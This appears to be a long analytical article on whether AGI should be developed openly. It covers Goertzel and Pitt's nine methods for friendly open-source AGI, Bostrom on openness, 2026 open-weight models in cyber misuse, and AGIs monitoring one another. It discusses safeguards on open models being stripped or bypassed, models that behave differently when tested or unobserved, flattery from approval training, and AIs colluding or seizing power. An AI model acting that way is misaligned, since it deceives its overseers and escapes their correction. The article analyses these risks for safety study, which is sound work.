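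Secrecy might not keep AGI out of the wrong hands, either. Someone could subvert the group's leaders, outsiders could seize the project by force, or a member could defect for power, money or revenge after a quarrel. History has many such cases, they wrote, so no group should be confident that it is immune. The consequences could also be worse than with open code, because whoever steals the only working AGI gains a monopoly.

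Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive and did not try to argue for it rigorously. They accepted that there were arguments against it and that neither approach would solve every problem. They also asked whether a useful middle way existed, but did not describe one.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A malicious group could take the public code and develop its own version. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged this danger, but answered that the many existing terrorist groups make little use of what is already public about many dangerous technologies. The people who join these groups tend not to be able to turn published research into working machines. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that nobody could estimate how strong this protection is. It seems especially weak for AGI, because a capable AGI could supply the engineering skill that the terrorists lack.

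Hibbard answered that benign and competent people should build AI faster than malicious and incompetent people, and that "good guy" AIs should then stop the bad ones. This gives the good AIs much of the Nanny's job. The plan needs time, and Hibbard expected slow progress up to human-level AI, then years or even decades before any explosion, because a new artificial mind would have to learn from experience of the world. A hard takeoff would leave no such interval. He expected democratic governments to win the race with an open design because they have more resources than any other institution.

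Humanity has arguably benefited from keeping the details of nuclear and biological weapons secret, which critics could cite against open-source AGI. Hibbard thought the comparison misleading because these weapons only destroy, so elites who use them lose wealth and legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful and could use the AI to stop everyone else from developing their own. This is a good reason to fear a secret AGI project, but it doesn't show that a public one would be safe from misuse by outsiders.

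Publication is also irreversible, because a team can't get back the copies of its code once it has released them. When people are unsure whether a system is dangerous, this is a reason to wait, since the team can still release the code later.

### Which things to open, and when

By 2016, openness divided people both inside and outside the field of AI safety. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that many feared letting a few people create AGI and choose its values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the short run from the long run in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). In the short run, free code and published ideas spread useful technology at almost no cost, and he expected the effects to be good on balance. In the long run, he saw two harder problems: the "control problem" of making an AI do what its designers intend, and the "political problem" of getting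 the people who hold it to use it for the common good.

Bostrom's main worry was that openness would make the race to develop AI closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the lead. Suppose a safety method takes six months of work after the AI is otherwise finished. A project with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead can't. The same goes for a safety method that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. Openness might also speed up AI development in general, but he expected that effect to be modest.

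He agreed with Hibbard that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits, but he doubted that it would always favor the public. If computing power is the bottleneck, open algorithms give more influence to governments, large companies and others who can already afford the computers. If the bottleneck is one last idea, openness allows a small group to add that idea to everyone else's published work and win.

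Bostrom also gave a better reason for outside review than Linus's law. Developers get plenty of feedback about whether their AI is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders may therefore improve safety more than they improve performance.

His verdict depended on what a project shares:

- **Safety methods:** sharing them is "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else.
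- **Goals and governance:** openness is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners.
- **Capabilities and forecasts:** openness helps society prepare, but it may also intensify the race.
- **Science and source code:** openness is useful early on and risky near the end.

This suggests that a project could start open and close later, as OpenAI eventually did. Bostrom saw that if a project can close at any time, its openness doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits, so people who fear a monopoly can't rely on it. He favored partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety and supervise a project's plans without receiving all its code. This is close to the separate proposal to make AGI projects visible.

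### A thousand users or one project

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people independently use an open AGI, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

A single closed project with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe looks much safer than open-source release, even though the project is a hundred times as dangerous as any one user.

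The builders would object that this calculation counts every misuse as a catastrophe. They assumed that other people with equally good AGIs could usually stop one bad user. If those people stop a share *c* of the attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe among *N* users becomes 1 − (1 − 0.001(1 − *c*))^*N*.

| Share of attempts contained | 1,000 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | over 99.9% |
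| 50% | 39% | 99% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

With 1,000 users, openness becomes safer once others can contain about nine attempts in ten. With 10,000 users, they must contain about 99 in 100. Containment doesn't reduce the risk from the closed project, because nobody outside it has a comparable AGI with which to stop it.

So the dispute is largely about *c*, which depends on the kind of attack. Bostrom imagined a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. A thousand well-meaning AGIs may be of little use against such a weapon.

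The AGIs may also not fail independently. Bostrom pointed out that AIs built from the same public code may share the same flaw. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one AGI fails by accident. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 fail together or not at all, the chance is only 0.1%. But if they did fail, no sound AGI would be left to contain the damage.

### Why open weights give reviewers less

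Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt had in mind programs that people write and others can read. Most open releases today are instead "open weights", meaning that the developer publishes the parameters of a trained neural network. These numbers determine the network's behavior, and there can be more than a trillion of them. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter the model.

Reviewers of source code can trace a fault to a particular line and submit a correction, but they can't do this with a model's weights, which can be a list of a trillion numbers. They can test an open-weight model, study its internal activity and retrain it, which is more than a closed model allows. But tests reveal only the behavior that somebody thought to test for, and without the training data and code, reviewers can't rebuild the model or trace the source of strange behavior. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*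 (2026) reports an examination of sixteen notable open releases, none of which provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Full openness is rare but possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland has released its model's weights, data and training code.

Open weights still allow many people to look for problems. The Chinese-language article *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) argued that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips but testing its safety takes far fewer, so open weights let more researchers and governments check it. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, so the article is partly a defense of Chinese policy, but its point about how many chips are needed is sound.

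Open-weight models are harder to repair than to test. Correcting the model does not fix copies already downloaded, and malicious users can undo the correction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Removing a safeguard is therefore easier than verifying that it works. The developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

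### How close open models are

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the gap on 3 December by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. The leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. He noted that laboratories might have reached those scores earlier with private models.

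Other measurements differ. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, on purpose or not, so the private-test figure deserves some weight.

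Even an eight-month lead would barely cover Bostrom's six months of safety work. But openness is only one cause of the pressure. In September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the index that Mozilla used and open-weight models held the next four, so a leading company that paused would have to worry about closed rivals first.

### Misuse and defense

The best evidence about harm comes from computer security. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should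 have such tools too, not only the chosen partners of closed laboratories, a commercial version of Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of elites. The model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

GLM-5.3's safeguards turned out to be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. But AISI has no such stake, and safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models.

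The public scrutiny behind Linus's law also helps attackers, because a published fix shows them where to look for a flaw. Mozilla publishes the Firefox browser's code, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backward from these fixes to the flaws. For about $1,000 in computing, it produced an attack that could read the files of anyone who loaded a malicious web page, and the method worked on six recent releases.

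Defenders have also benefited. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used an earlier model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

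In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful hacking model. Nathan Lambert, who has long defended open models, wrote that autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if its weights had leaked. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. A flood of critical vulnerabilities followed, in what some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his prediction, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since somebody still has to plant a malicious page.

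So far, open weights have strengthened both attackers and defenders without causing a catastrophe, which mildly supports the builders' assumption that others can contain the harm. But software is a favorable case, because companies can patch it after someone finds a flaw. The delay before open models catch up has helped as well. Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview months before GLM-5.3 arrived, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This approach falls between open and closed development, but it works only while closed models stay ahead and their owners share them with defenders.

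### How governments treat open releases

The United States has placed few restrictions on open releases. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that the scheme did not cover open ones. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests open models, but its assessments can come too late to affect a release. For example, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, when anyone could already have obtained a copy.

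China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft uses numerical criteria, including more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. Yuyuan Tantian explained, however, that developers who open-source their technology would get a nearly automatic license and that the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

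Registration notifies the Chinese government of a release while it can still be prevented. But Yuyuan Tantian described the draft's main concerns as sensitive national data, uses in areas such as defense and critical infrastructure, and the technology behind chips and computing clusters. None of these covers what people might do with a model after downloading it.

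## Nine ways to tilt open-source AGI toward friendliness

Publishing an AGI's code does nothing by itself to make the AGI ethical. Goertzel and Pitt therefore spent most of their 2012 paper on what a project could do about its machine, its teachers and its timetable. They recommended nine things:

1. Build the AGI so that it can acquire all the kinds of ethical knowledge people have.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
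3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the global brain.
6. Help people with opposed views reach a deep consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

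Goertzel and Pitt did not guarantee that the nine methods would produce a friendly AGI. They thought the methods together should improve the odds, but that nobody could estimate by how much, and they admitted that none of the nine was well understood. Such modest claims are hard to refute, because even a reader who thinks the methods would only raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% can agree with them.

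Goertzel and Pitt wrote that some of their suggestions assume an open project, but they didn't separate these from the rest. Most of the suggestions don't need published code. A closed company can design its AGI's memory and goals, teach it, slow down its self-improvement and start early. It can also connect the AGI to the internet and to millions of people, and use whatever consensus about values those people reach. Open source matters most for two suggestions. One is the community of AGIs, if its members are to have independent owners who can inspect one another's machines. The other is joint progress in software and theory, because outside theorists need a real system to study. A closed project could manage only a weaker version of these two, with copies of its own AGI and ethicists it employs.

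### Ethical knowledge in six kinds of memory

Goertzel (2002) pointed out that when someone uses an ordinary AI program to do something immoral, a human is to blame. But an AGI that acts autonomously needs its own ethical judgment. Goertzel and Pitt thought that human ethical judgment combines several faculties. They matched these to six kinds of memory and suggested how OpenCog might acquire each faculty.

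| Memory | Ethical ability | How OpenCog might acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (events) | Judging a case by similar earlier ones | A teacher comments on its choices in staged situations, and it starts out wanting the teacher's approval |
| Sensorimotor (perception and movement) | Feeling what another person feels | An interface detects someone's emotion and brings related knowledge to the center of its attention |
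| Declarative (facts) | Reasoning about right and wrong | Programmers supply ethical statements, or the system extracts them from experience, and it applies them with probabilistic logic |
| Procedural (skills) | Doing right by habit | Procedures already evaluated in similar situations guide the construction of new ones |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Paying enough attention to ethical considerations | Patterns of attention fade slowly, so good early habits may resist bad replacements |
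| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as deciding when an end justifies the means | It records explicit goals in a logic that allows for uncertainty, and implicit ones as habitual patterns of activity |

By 2012, OpenCog had a general store of knowledge, the AtomSpace, and networks that directed its attention. The ethical uses in the table were still suggestions, and Goertzel and Pitt reported no trials of them. The full design had not yet been built. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) gave what he called a qualitative argument that a completed system would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a rich enough world.

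An AGI with all six abilities could still behave badly, just as a good swindler can read people's feelings accurately, know what they consider right, and still cheat them. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that the capacity for ethics is not enough, and they relied on teaching to give the AGI the right values.

### Teaching by stages

They based their lesson plan on a theory of moral development that Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had published in 2008. The theory combined the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's work on reasoning about justice with Carol Gilligan's on empathy. A "pre-ethical" mind shows no consistent concern for others. A "conventional" one understands fairness, law and why the Golden Rule makes sense. A "mature" one uses reason to extend its empathy to people and situations unlike any it has known. An "enlightened" one gives up moral certainty and stays open to revising even its deepest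 beliefs.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to match each lesson to the AGI's stage of development. A lecture on the nature of justice would be mere words to an AGI that had not yet learned to share with its peers. They also wanted teachers to explain the reasons for praise and blame, and to be seen following their own principles. If a teacher's actions seemed to contradict a lesson, the AGI should ask about it, since the discrepancy might reveal a subtlety it had missed. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, likewise wanted an AGI's principles to fit together logically and to appear in its own experience.

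OpenCog already controlled characters in virtual worlds, so Goertzel and Pitt planned to have human players teach the AGI. It would talk and act with them in a shared game world and watch how they rewarded or scolded one another. At first it would need lessons in each game world and robot body it used. With enough varied experience, it could work out what the lessons had in common.

The plan assumes that good behavior during teaching carries over to new situations, but this could fail in two ways. The AGI might learn something too narrow, such as a rule about sharing that applies only to objects in the game. Or, since it starts out wanting approval, it might learn to win approval and behave differently once nobody can scold it. Varied lessons and careful explanations are a good way to prevent narrow rules, but they do much less to prevent approval-seeking, because an AGI that cares about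 people and one that wants to please its teacher may give the same answers in every lesson.

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, took up Goertzel and Pitt's project but thought mainstream ethics was poor material for teaching AGIs, because it trains people to judge alone, by applying a principle to a dilemma. Kohlberg had studied moral development with dilemmas of this kind. Cox gave an example from the philosopher Michael Sandel's course at Harvard, in which students were asked whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient whose organs could save four others. One student suggested taking the organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, to save the other three. Sandel remarked that this spoiled the point of the example, but Cox thought it was the kind of thinking to encourage. He wanted AGIs to learn negotiation, in which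 the parties look for new options until all of them consent, and to treat others as those others wish to be treated. He conceded that an AGI might still negotiate in bad faith, as Hitler did with Chamberlain.

Today's developers do teach values, but in the reverse order. A large language model first learns from a vast amount of text, so it can discuss theories of justice before it has any experience of sharing. Developers then train it to behave as they want, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, so much of the teaching still relies on approval.

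The weak point is still getting good behavior in training to carry over to other situations. Training on human ratings can lead a model to flatter users instead of correcting them, which is a mild form of seeking approval. Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, and when they can, a good test result is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

### A few top goals

Goertzel and Pitt modeled the AGI's ethical knowledge on the human mind but advised against doing the same with its motivation. Humans drop goals, pursue conflicting ones, and often misjudge which ones they are pursuing. People with unchecked power tend to abuse it, and someone able to outwit the rest of humanity might see no reason to keep to the social contract. Human empathy also develops from having a body and parents, so a human-like mind in a plastic robot would still be an artificial creature.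 Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged the counterargument that human brains are at least known to support moderately ethical behavior, whereas nobody knows what less human designs will do.

Their alternative was to give the AGI one or more top goals, let it derive subgoals from them, and have these goals govern a significant share of its activity, though not necessarily all of it. OpenCog's design also allowed "spontaneous" activity, on the grounds that the route to a goal is often unclear. The system could check whether such activity was likely to harm its goals. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that an explicit goal might not control what the machine does, because other internal processes could work against that goal.

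This method had the most working software behind it. OpenCog's game characters ran on a motivational system taken from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory. *OpenPsi*, by Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, turned part of that theory into a formal model that controlled a virtual robot in a game. A character had to keep up its energy, a demand for "certainty" led it to explore, and a demand for "affiliation" led it to seek company. But Goertzel and Pitt reported that even the social motives were not chosen specifically to promote friendliness. The team was still learning how the demands interacted, so in 2012 OpenCog's goal system lacked the ethical goals that were supposed to be at the top.

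Stable goals also fit awkwardly with the theory of moral stages. A mind at the final, enlightened stage is open to changing its deepest ethical beliefs and takes what Goertzel and Pitt called an "adaptive, insightful approach to civil disobedience". Many people would admire these traits in a person, but a superhuman machine that had them would be willing to revise its top goals and break the law when it saw fit. Goertzel and Pitt said that whether to make the top goals immutable was an important decision, but they left it open.

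Goertzel's GOLEM (goal-oriented learning meta-architecture) strongly favors stability. The framework wraps around another AGI and lets that system change itself only in ways predicted to serve its original goals better. Goertzel argued informally that such a machine would either keep those goals or stop acting.

Goertzel had described a similar design in *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), a blog post named after a friend's joke that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals. The "parent" is a separate component that scores possible future worlds by how well they fulfill the goal. The rest of the machine searches for better programs to run itself, checks its prediction methods against its own past, and adopts the program most likely to lead to a high-scoring world. A few parts are fixed, and one of the machine's goals is to preserve this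 arrangement. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove the arrangement would last if the parent worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof before other work distracted him.

Goertzel thought updating the goal would be harder than the proof. The parent has to update it as the world changes while keeping to its original spirit, which he called "a very subjective thing". So even if this design worked completely, friendliness would remain undefined. A reader, Bob Mottram, objected that any fixed goal more elaborate than survival must eventually break down in a changing world. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run, but he thought the design could still be useful for a while. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) sought ways for an AGI to keep its goals or change them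 at a moderate pace, and accepted either outcome.

### Slow self-improvement, with humans involved

Goertzel and Pitt didn't know whether a hard takeoff was possible, because nobody had experimented with such a process and it might run into unexpected bottlenecks or shortcuts. As a precaution, they wanted to keep an AGI from improving itself in isolation by giving it a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself. This would presumably make it less likely to change in ways nobody wanted. They noted the irony that this is almost the opposite of "boxing", the proposal to confine an AGI and limit its contact with the world.

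In OpenCog, the motivation to consult humans would presumably be one of the top goals. The method could not be tested in 2012, because OpenCog could not improve itself in this way. It assumes that the people the AGI consults understand the changes it proposes. They probably would at first, which is when Goertzel and Pitt most wanted them involved, but the changes become harder to understand with each improvement. People who advocate boxing would add that a machine in constant conversation with humans has many chances to persuade them.

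Consultation also takes time. Suppose an AGI can design and test an improvement in a day, and human reviewers need a week to approve it. A rival that skips the review makes eight improvements in the time the careful project makes one. Goertzel and Pitt conceded that their method might slow self-improvement, and nothing in it prevents a rival from skipping review. The method fails in a hard takeoff unless the AGI that takes off is the one that consults humans. In the LessWrong thread *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, the person who shared the paper thought that the whole approach would fail under a hard takeoff or a serious "hardware overhang", in which far more computing power is available than the first AGI needs, but that it might work otherwise, or if the takeoff came some time after the first AGIs.

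In 2026, AI systems do part of the work of improving AI. Developers use their own models to write code and help with experiments, but people still supervise the work and decide what goes into the next model. People stay involved because of company policy and the limits of the models. Goertzel and Pitt had in mind a built-in wish to consult people, which would have to last after those limits were gone.

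### Ethical theory and the case for building sooner

Goertzel and Pitt expected to revise most of their ideas as AGI progressed. Ideally, intelligence would advance slowly enough for researchers to study each new system, correct their ethical theory and change the next design. OpenCog was supposed to work this way, with the same people building the system and theorizing about it. By 2012 they had the theory of moral stages and some game characters, but no system advanced enough to test the theory seriously. They also complained that funders and individual researchers paid little attention to the subject.

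The method assumes that somebody can control the pace. A world government or an AI Nanny could do so, but Goertzel and Pitt set both aside and proposed starting at once, which any team could do. Computers, programming languages and algorithms were improving quickly, so turning the same ideas into a working AGI would take longer in 2012 than in 2022. They thought AGI was then developing too slowly to get ahead of ethical theory. If researchers waited until the tools were fast, people who cared little about ethics could rush ahead by brute force. Starting early was also their best answer to careless rivals, since a careful team with a long head start has time to stop and consult.

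Some made-up numbers illustrate the tradeoff in starting early. Suppose an AGI takes ten years of work at 2012 speeds, and better tools double the speed of work every two years. A team that starts in 2012 finishes in about 4.3 years, while a team that starts in 2022 works 32 times as fast from its first day and finishes in under four months. Starting early therefore gives theorists more than four years to study a developing system instead of a few months. But it also moves the arrival of AGI from 2022 to 2016, so theorists have only 4.3 years from 2012 until AGI arrives, instead of more than ten.

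Which of these matters more depends on whether theorists need an AGI to study. Goertzel thought good theory would come from experiments on early AGIs. If so, the extra years before anyone has such a system are mostly wasted. Muehlhauser and Salamon, who had doubted that a Nanny would be easier than Friendly AI, urged in 2012 that work on safety outpace work on capability. If theorists can make progress without an AGI, building one early takes away time they could have used. The record since then gives little support to either side. In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel judged that in the sixty years since I. J. Good's article, people had discussed what happens to a self-improving mind's values "a great deal" but had seriously dealt with the question "rather little".

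Starting early has another drawback in an open project, because a careless team can later run whatever the careful team published on faster computers. On the other hand, waiting increases the hardware overhang, so anyone who fears a sudden jump has a reason to want the first AGI built while computing power is scarce. One commenter in the LessWrong thread found the argument shaky and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed it, which is true but doesn't make the argument wrong.

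It does depend on slow hardware being what holds AGI back. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that can do AI research could become dramatically more capable through better software alone, on the chips they already have. An early AGI that could improve its own software this way might have given the theorists of 2012 far less time than Goertzel and Pitt hoped. In any case, the data centers of 2026 have ended the hardware scarcity they wanted to exploit.

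## Many AGIs as a check on any one of them

Most of the nine methods try to make each AGI good. The community of AGIs is a precaution in case that fails. Goertzel and Pitt reasoned that if many AGIs have similar power and roughly similar ethics, and one starts to go "off the rails", the others can correct it, even though people might not be powerful enough to do so.

Having many AGIs is attractive because no single one has to be perfect. But most of them have to be sound, and the sound ones have to notice when another goes wrong and act together while they are still strong enough to stop it.

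### A contract that its members enforce

Goertzel and Pitt took the idea from Omohundro's 2009 talk *Creating a Cooperative Future*. Omohundro expected a mixed population of humans, AIs and hybrids, only some of them designed to cooperate. He wanted a social contract that the participants would enforce themselves. It had to withstand malicious members, accidental runaways, collusion and deception, and preserve human rights and property rights.

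Omohundro's simplest example was driving on the right. No driver gains by switching sides alone, so the rule nearly enforces itself, and changing it takes a coordinated effort like Sweden's in 1967. Most rules are harder to keep because a cheat gains from breaking them, and he looked to biology for ways to enforce those. Cancer cells stop cooperating with the rest of the body, and the immune system attacks them, much as police and courts deal with criminals. AIs would likewise monitor one another and act as a group to punish offenders, along with any members who refused to punish. The monitors would be monitored too. The contract would limit the power of any individual and forbid certain kinds of collusion.

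Omohundro thought a strong AI would accept such a contract because fighting would be too wasteful. Two AIs in conflict would each make their own physical structure so complicated that the other wasted resources trying to sense and predict it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought it would give both sides a reason to prefer peace. Even a weaker AI might survive beside a stronger one, since posing a hard problem can take much less work than solving it. This argument assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

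Hard puzzles are better at protecting secrets than territory, because an AI that wants its neighbor's land and electricity may be able to destroy the neighbor without predicting it in detail. Omohundro's slides raise the question of whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins. He also said that people would need AIs to help design the contract and would have to trust those AIs first.

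### Reading one another's minds

Good behavior from an AGI that is still weak proves little, as the Institute had argued. Goertzel and Pitt thought AGIs could check one another better if they could inspect each other's minds as well as their conduct.

How easily one AGI can follow another's reasoning depends on how they store what they know. The ideal case was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical statements. Every copy of Cyc uses the same vocabulary, so one copy could follow another's reasoning fairly easily. But most AGI researchers doubted that such a system could become very intelligent on affordable computers. OpenCog combined explicit logic with patterns closer to those in a neural network, and each copy would form new concepts from its own experience. Some of those concepts might have no short equivalent in another copy. A scheme called Psynese was supposed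 to translate between copies, but as of 2012 nobody had implemented it.

Today's leading neural networks are even less like Cyc. Agents built by different developers can exchange messages through shared protocols, but a message contains only what the sender puts in it. Researchers can identify some of the concepts inside a network, and they can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, judged that these methods could not yet replace thorough tests of behavior. Other AGIs would therefore have to judge a modern AGI mostly by its behavior.

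Mutual inspection also works best among AGIs with similar designs, which tend to have the same flaws. Suppose, for example, that there are five AGIs, each with a 10% chance of seriously flawed values, and that the check works as long as at least three are sound.

- If the flaws are independent, the check fails about 0.9% of the time.
- If all five are copies of one model, it fails 10% of the time, so the other four add nothing.
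- If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that they all share, and the rest of each AGI's risk is independent, it fails about 5% of the time. Adding more AGIs can't bring that below 5%.

The usual reply is to build AGIs with different designs. That would help, but the AGIs would find it harder to understand one another. Real diversity is also hard to achieve, because competing companies train their models on much of the same text, using similar methods.

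Goertzel and Pitt took some comfort from networks that already run without a central authority. BitTorrent programs, which share files, guard against "leechers" who download without uploading, and Bitcoin secures payments without a bank. Both depend on most participants following the rules. A lone attacker would find it very hard to take over most of a huge network, but a flaw in a widely shared design could corrupt the majority without any attacker.

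### Why competitors might behave well

The proposal assumes that the AGIs have decent ethics to enforce. Some of the builders' allies thought that competition and intelligence would produce them.

Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, argued that human moral codes spread because societies that obeyed them prospered, even when a rule went against an individual's interests. He advised against special instructions to protect humans, since smarter machines would find the loopholes, and argued that machines needed an ethics as valuable to them as to people. In a later talk with the same title, he listed traits he expected to survive once AIs designed their own successors: love of knowledge, self-interest, a long planning horizon and the ability to guarantee one's own trustworthiness.

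His evidence came from tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Programs that scored well had more copies in the next generation, and over time cooperative programs took over. Hall observed that the successful newcomer was often slightly nicer than the population around it, while a much nicer program would have been "eaten alive". He called this the "moral ladder". An AI that understood the ladder would seek out honest partners, and it could prove its own honesty by publishing the code of its utility function, the part of the program that scores outcomes.

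The game also shows where the argument stops working. In the standard version, two cooperators get 3 points each and two cheats get 1 each, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. Suppose each round has a chance *w* of being followed by another, and a player who catches a cheat never cooperates with it again. Constant cheating then pays only if the chance of getting caught in a given round is below

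(1 − *w*) / *w*.

When *w* is 0.99, the threshold is about 1%, so even careless neighbors would deter a patient AI from cheating. This supports Hall, who expected intelligent neighbors to catch more cheats and farsighted AIs to care more about being caught. When *w* is 0.9, the threshold rises to 11%. An AI planning a permanent takeover expects no further rounds, so the threat of losing its partners' cooperation can't deter it.

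As Goertzel and Pitt summarize it, Waser's case for cooperation rested on evolution, human history and the economic advantages of working together. But most of the cooperation in that history was between partners who had something to offer or could retaliate. Humans, for example, cooperate with each other on a larger scale than any other mammal does, but they also farm many other mammals.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that it matters more for future robots to respect law than to share our values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) disagreed with two dozen experts at a workshop, who had mostly thought it very important that robots have the right values. He compared the question to choosing a country to live in, where a sensible emigrant looks for prosperity and protection from theft rather than a survey of the inhabitants' values. Once robots become far more capable than people,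 he argued, humans will be like retirees, who need little more than respect for their property. Even a small share of such a rich economy could support them comfortably. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he added that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers.

Hanson's optimism depends on the robots using the same law among themselves as they use with humans, which would give them a reason to keep it strong. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* sets out the obvious objection, though its author had come partway toward Hanson's view. A powerful AI gains from taking a person's property if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of what the person would have produced with it. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because engines had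 made their work worth less than their feed. Hanson could answer that horses owned nothing, but AGIs could also take people's property lawfully by talking them into a series of bad trades.

Law can also protect some groups and exclude others, as it did in slaveholding societies that strictly enforced property rights among citizens. The comparison with retirement also leaves out some of the reasons pensions are safe. Retired people vote, and workers have a reason to protect pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. AGIs would lack that reason, since they don't expect to become human.

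*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* argues instead that trade is a poor substitute for an AI that wants people to be happy. That is true, but Hanson was looking for something that would work without such an AI.

### When one AGI pulls ahead

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that a society of AGIs offers no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics change. The others would keep their values but lose the power to defend them.

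Illustrative numbers show how much depends on speed. Suppose 100 AGIs start with equal power, and one doubles its power every week while the rest double theirs every year. It exceeds the other 99 combined in about seven weeks. If it doubles every six months instead, it needs about 6.6 years. For *N* AGIs, where the fast one doubles every *d* years and the others every *D* years, the time in years is

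*t* = log₂(*N* − 1) / (1/*d* − 1/*D*).

| AGIs at the start | One doubles weekly | One doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 weeks | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 6.8 weeks | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 | 10.2 weeks | 10.0 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20.3 weeks | 19.9 years |

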